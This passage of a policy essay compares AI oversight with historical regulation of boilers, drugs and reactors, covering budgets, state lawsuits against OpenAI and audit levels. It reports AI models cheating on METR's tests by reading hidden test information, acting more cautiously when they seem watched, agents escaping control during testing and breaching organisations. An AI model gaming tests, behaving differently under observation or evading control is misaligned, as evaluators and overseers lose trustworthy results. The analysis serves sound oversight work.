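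How a federal law should treat state laws may be the hardest point to settle. Developers would prefer one set of rules, but if a weak federal law replaced the Illinois audit, outsiders would know less than if Congress did nothing. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

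Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and they are well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto by Trump.

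### Staff, money and access

Published figures on the main agencies' resources are patchy, and those below date from 2024 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models but cannot regulate developers.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 125 | More than 100 technical staff | No firm public figure |
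| Yearly budget | No separate public figure | About £66 million | Up to $10 million, for its predecessor in 2024 |
| Pay for specialists | EU civil service scales | Up to about £145,000 | Generally below $200,000, under federal limits |
| Access to models | Can demand it by law | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, the British institute's yearly budget would last less than two and a half days and CAISI's about six and a half hours. An agency doesn't need to match a developer's spending, because checking a model costs far less than building one, but checking is becoming more expensive too. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of computing. If CAISI had to pay that much for each investigation, 25 of them would use up its yearly budget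 of about $10 million.

ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each spend about $600 a day on AI tokens, the units by which companies bill for model use, and that some spend more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, close to a specialist's salary at CAISI. A government tester on a tight budget would have to read by hand, or leave unread, material that a developer can search with its own models.

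The AI Office's 125 staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and they work on much more than frontier models. The number who could examine a model themselves would be a better measure of regulatory capacity, but the Commission has not published that number. So although the EU has the strongest legal powers, it is unclear how many models it could examine in a year.

American states are starting with less. In late 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Under the Illinois bill, large developers would share the cost of administering the law, so the state's emergency management agency would not have to take money from its other work. A developer could not avoid the fee by switching agencies, as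 a company can by switching auditors.

States also have a financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This gives officials a reason to be lenient with both companies, but Bonta still sued OpenAI.

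### The lawsuits against OpenAI

States have so far challenged AI companies mainly with general consumer and nuisance laws. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. Florida's Attorney General's Office calls this the first such case by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). By November at least eight states were suing over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to users, for example by giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging suicide. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the product.

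Bonta filed California's suit on 16 November over what OpenAI did before selling a model. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and misled the public about its precautions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports of losing control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's lack of openness makes it impossible to know the extent of the problem.

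In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replies that California's suit singles out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests, which supports his claim that other companies share the problem. But other companies' failures do not show whether OpenAI's statements about its own precautions were true.

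Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which deals with harm to a whole community. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements, a company can face legal consequences for breaking voluntary safety promises. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe at most $200,000, but courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

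## Which lessons carry over to AI?

Steamboat inspectors had a pressure test and drug regulators had the controlled trial, but nobody has an equally good way to find out whether an AI model is dangerous. Until someone develops one, rules that depend on a pass mark will work less well for AI than they did for boilers and drugs. The lessons about who chooses an inspector, who pays and who may publish depend much less on such a test. AI is in some ways easier to monitor than the older technologies.

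### AI has no pressure test

A boiler under a pressure test either held or leaked. A second inspector could repeat the test, and being watched could not make the boiler perform better.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. On one task its draft answers included code that revealed information about METR's hidden tests, and on another it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

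| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Scoring cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded without the shortcut, while scoring it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but because the independent measurement had failed, it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

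METR also saw the model reason about the test it was taking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, that gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the user appeared to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

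Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar defect. Their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, likewise wants to sample models when they do not appear to be under test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use cannot reveal a new problem before it happens. Evaluators probably need both methods, using laboratory tests to look for dangers in advance and samples of real use to check whether the test results hold.

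Test results may not apply elsewhere, even if a model behaves naturally during the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to groups of agents. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents that had found a way to communicate, so a test of one agent could hardly have predicted it.

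Evaluators have no common standard either. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that this makes results hard to compare. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found no consensus on who should set standards for AI assessors. People from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to set them. But inspectors can use a good test long before they have a complete standard. Congress required the pressure test for boilers 62 years before the engineers' boiler code appeared.

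A regulator can also reject poor evidence without having a perfect test, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. An AI regulator could, for example, reject a developer's evidence if it left out a study of internal use. The regulator would have more trouble saying what evidence would be enough.

### What the other remedies needed

| Remedy | What it needed | What AI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of drugs before sale | A product that stays the same and does little harm before it is sold | Models that change after release and can do harm during testing |
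| Repeat readings of factory pollution | A measurement that a second person can make | Tests that anyone with access to the same model can run again |
| Confidential reports by pilots | A trusted body with no power to punish | Anonymous reporting channels, but inside the developers |
| Peer inspection of reactors | Companies that all suffer if one fails | Some shared reputation, but also intense rivalry |
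| Boiler insurance | Records of past losses | Almost no record of catastrophic losses |
| The ozone treaty | Few producers, substitutes and limits on trade with outsiders | Few producers, but no obvious substitute and no treaty |

A drug's composition stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing a model's filters, tools and instructions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Models also improve faster than legislatures act. Anthropic's models solved 2 per cent of a set of software tasks in October 2023 and 49 per cent a year later, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes for Regulations as Britain Launches AI Testing Platform*. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026 and the first audits are due 18 months later, so the auditors will probably examine models that did not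 exist when legislators voted.

Approval before sale, as with drugs, would also come too late for AI, because a developer's own agents can cause damage before the developer sells anything. Congress dealt with a smaller version of this problem in 1962, when it extended the FDA's control to drug trials. The equivalent for AI would be a review before a developer uses a new model widely inside the company. Nuclear regulation is a closer precedent, because regulators license the operation of a reactor and not just its sale.

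AI developers have a better reason for secrecy than most of the companies in the historical cases. A report that explains how a model could help make a weapon might be dangerous, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. But officials can misuse this argument. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its accident study from the public after showing drafts to a trade association, so military security can't have been the reason.

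Technical methods can reduce the conflict between secrecy and access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents the company from training a model to pass the test, and lets a government test for dangers it does not want to describe.

Boiler insurers could learn from frequent explosions what made a boiler unsafe. For catastrophic AI risks, insurers have no trusted outside basis for judgment, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recommend creating inspection bodies for AI before the first disaster, modeled on the German associations now known as TÜV. Those associations, however, began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

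### Rival states and the nuclear comparison

AI developers and governments worry about foreign competition, a concern that American steamboat owners did not have to weigh against strict inspection. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that fear of falling behind China has helped to leave safety decisions with the companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. The ozone treaty dealt with a similar fear by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, but a hidden training run is harder for inspectors to find than a chemical factory.

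*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. These works mention several differences between the two technologies: software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI whereas governments controlled early nuclear research, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced a shared view of AI's danger. Some researchers therefore prefer to control the advanced chips that AI needs. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

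Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can help even if the two are not closely alike. The comparison supplies ideas such as deterrence, as well as examples of failed plans to avoid. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Nuclear history also shows that governments have seriously considered radical proposals. Hatz chose works that explicitly draw lessons from nuclear history, so her review cannot show how many researchers consider the comparison useless.

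The works on domestic safety rules are more optimistic, and most also draw on aviation, medicine or finance. Some propose that private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body tests models for the most serious dangers. This would avoid leaving all the checking to private firms, but the public body would have to compete with developers for engineers.

### Where AI is easier to oversee

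An AI regulator needs to watch only a handful of frontier developers, while Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of factories to watch. But having so few potential clients makes auditors more dependent on each one. Enron was a small part of Arthur Andersen's business, whereas an evaluator with five possible clients would lose a fifth of them by offending one.

AI also leaves better records than chimney smoke, which an inspector cannot recover a month later. An investigator can read what an agent did and run the same model again. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that 15 could build on technology that commercial providers already run. That does not make them ready for regulators, because the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates, and Ansari considered none of the 20 adequate against a powerful state.

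The makers of leaded petrol insisted that it was safe, whereas some AI developers have warned the public about AI's dangers. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic told governments in 2024 that they had 18 months to regulate and that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". That period ended in spring 2026, a few months before the European Commission could enforce its AI rules. Such warnings make it harder to claim that nobody foresaw the danger, but a company that warns about AI in general can still conceal a bad result for its own model.

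### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits. Several of his co-authors work for evaluators that could gain business from them. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can pass its tests while a riskier internal version goes unexamined. A safe model can also become dangerous when a developer gives it new tools. Their four levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

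| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities and failed safeguards | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some of the model's inner workings, company records and staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
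| 3, high | Years; all models, relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

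Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if investment began quickly. The cost figures are rough guesses. Apollo spent four months at OpenAI, which is long enough for level 2, but its access to staff and records appears narrower than that level requires.

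The distinction between error and fraud is the most useful part of the scheme. Financial auditors have a poor record of finding deliberate fraud, so auditors should not claim that a cheap audit rules it out. A level 2 audit might have caught Merrell's careless thalidomide application, but a company as determined to deceive as the tobacco companies were could probably have fooled the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues take other lessons from food and product testing. Farmers, dairies and government inspectors each test milk, so one can catch what another misses. After contaminated baby formula put thousands of Chinese babies in hospital in 2008, parents distrusted Chinese milk for at least a decade, which hurt honest producers too. Product testing shows that demand for tests can create a large laboratory industry, though governments often had to require the tests before every manufacturer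 took part.

They also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as Grossman's buyers did when a seller stayed silent. But they let the audited company pay for its own audit below level 3, and require someone else to pay only from level 3 upwards. The Gujarat experiment suggests that independent payment should start earlier, because auditors there misreported in short, cheap audits that the factories had paid for.

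Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But auditors who work alongside staff may befriend them and find it harder to criticise them. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors regularly and having an outside organisation employ them would reduce that risk, though nobody has measured by how much.

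### A simulated market for AI tests

Evaluators often keep test questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to examine how this affects a market. The simulation had six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers, and ran for 40 monthly rounds. Developers had different abilities in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and invested in what they thought would raise test scores and appeal to customers. Customers chose models partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depended on what the models could actually do.

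For each of 13 tests, the researchers calculated:

gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the test

In runs where language models made the developers' decisions, replacing public tests with private ones shrank the gap on ten tests and widened it on three. When fixed rules made the decisions instead, the gap shrank on nine.

The gap sometimes widened because the researchers assumed that a private test measures a slightly different mix of abilities from its public version. Suppose a public medical test weights knowledge at 65 per cent and reasoning at 35 per cent, and a model scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. Its total is 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the total rises to 65, although the model is no better at medicine.

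When the researchers gave the private tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. The result follows largely from their assumption about weights, and they did not check whether real private tests have this fault. They also chose the customers' needs themselves, and they say the simulation "predicts no real market". The simulation concerns general usefulness more than dangerous abilities, so it is weak evidence about safety audits, but it gives evaluators a reason to check that a secret test measures the same thing as the public one.

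### Objections to AI audits

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that outside testers can change companies' behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites her view that finance and aviation show the limits of outside checks. The history mostly supports her. At Peach Bottom, private criticism achieved little until the regulator closed the plant. Crash investigators have done better even though they can't give orders, perhaps partly because the Secretary of Transportation must explain in writing any refusal to adopt their recommendations. Legislators could require the same of AI developers at little cost.

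Bogen also co-wrote a paper that warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large firms because small ones cannot afford to comply. This happened to some extent with drugs, where innovation became concentrated in large companies after 1962. Illinois avoids much of the problem by requiring audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million. Even a $600,000 audit would cost a company of that size only about 0.1 per cent of its revenue. However, a small company with a dangerous model would escape the audit. Large firms may also influence the standards themselves. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* points to calls in the tobacco, drug and oil industries for binding rules on dealings between government and companies.

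Bogen notes in the same paper that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights and liberties. California's definition of a critical incident has this weakness. But there is little sign that concern about catastrophes has stopped officials from pursuing everyday harms, since several states are suing OpenAI over injuries to users. Auditors have reason to study small failures even if they care only about large ones, as the leak at Three Mile Island showed. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and self-harm among the risks that an audit should cover.

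Laws already in force provide the best evidence that early rules can become outdated. The European and Californian thresholds count the computing used to train a model, but developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. In Ansari's example, an ability might need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once, but only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. The numbers are illustrative, but 10²⁴ is below both thresholds.

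There is a case for AI rules that officials can revise, as they did with the gene-splicing guidelines and the ozone treaty. A legislature can require testing, incident reports and access for auditors, and let a specialist body update the thresholds and tests. Waiting for better evidence before making rules makes little sense if the first harm could be catastrophic.
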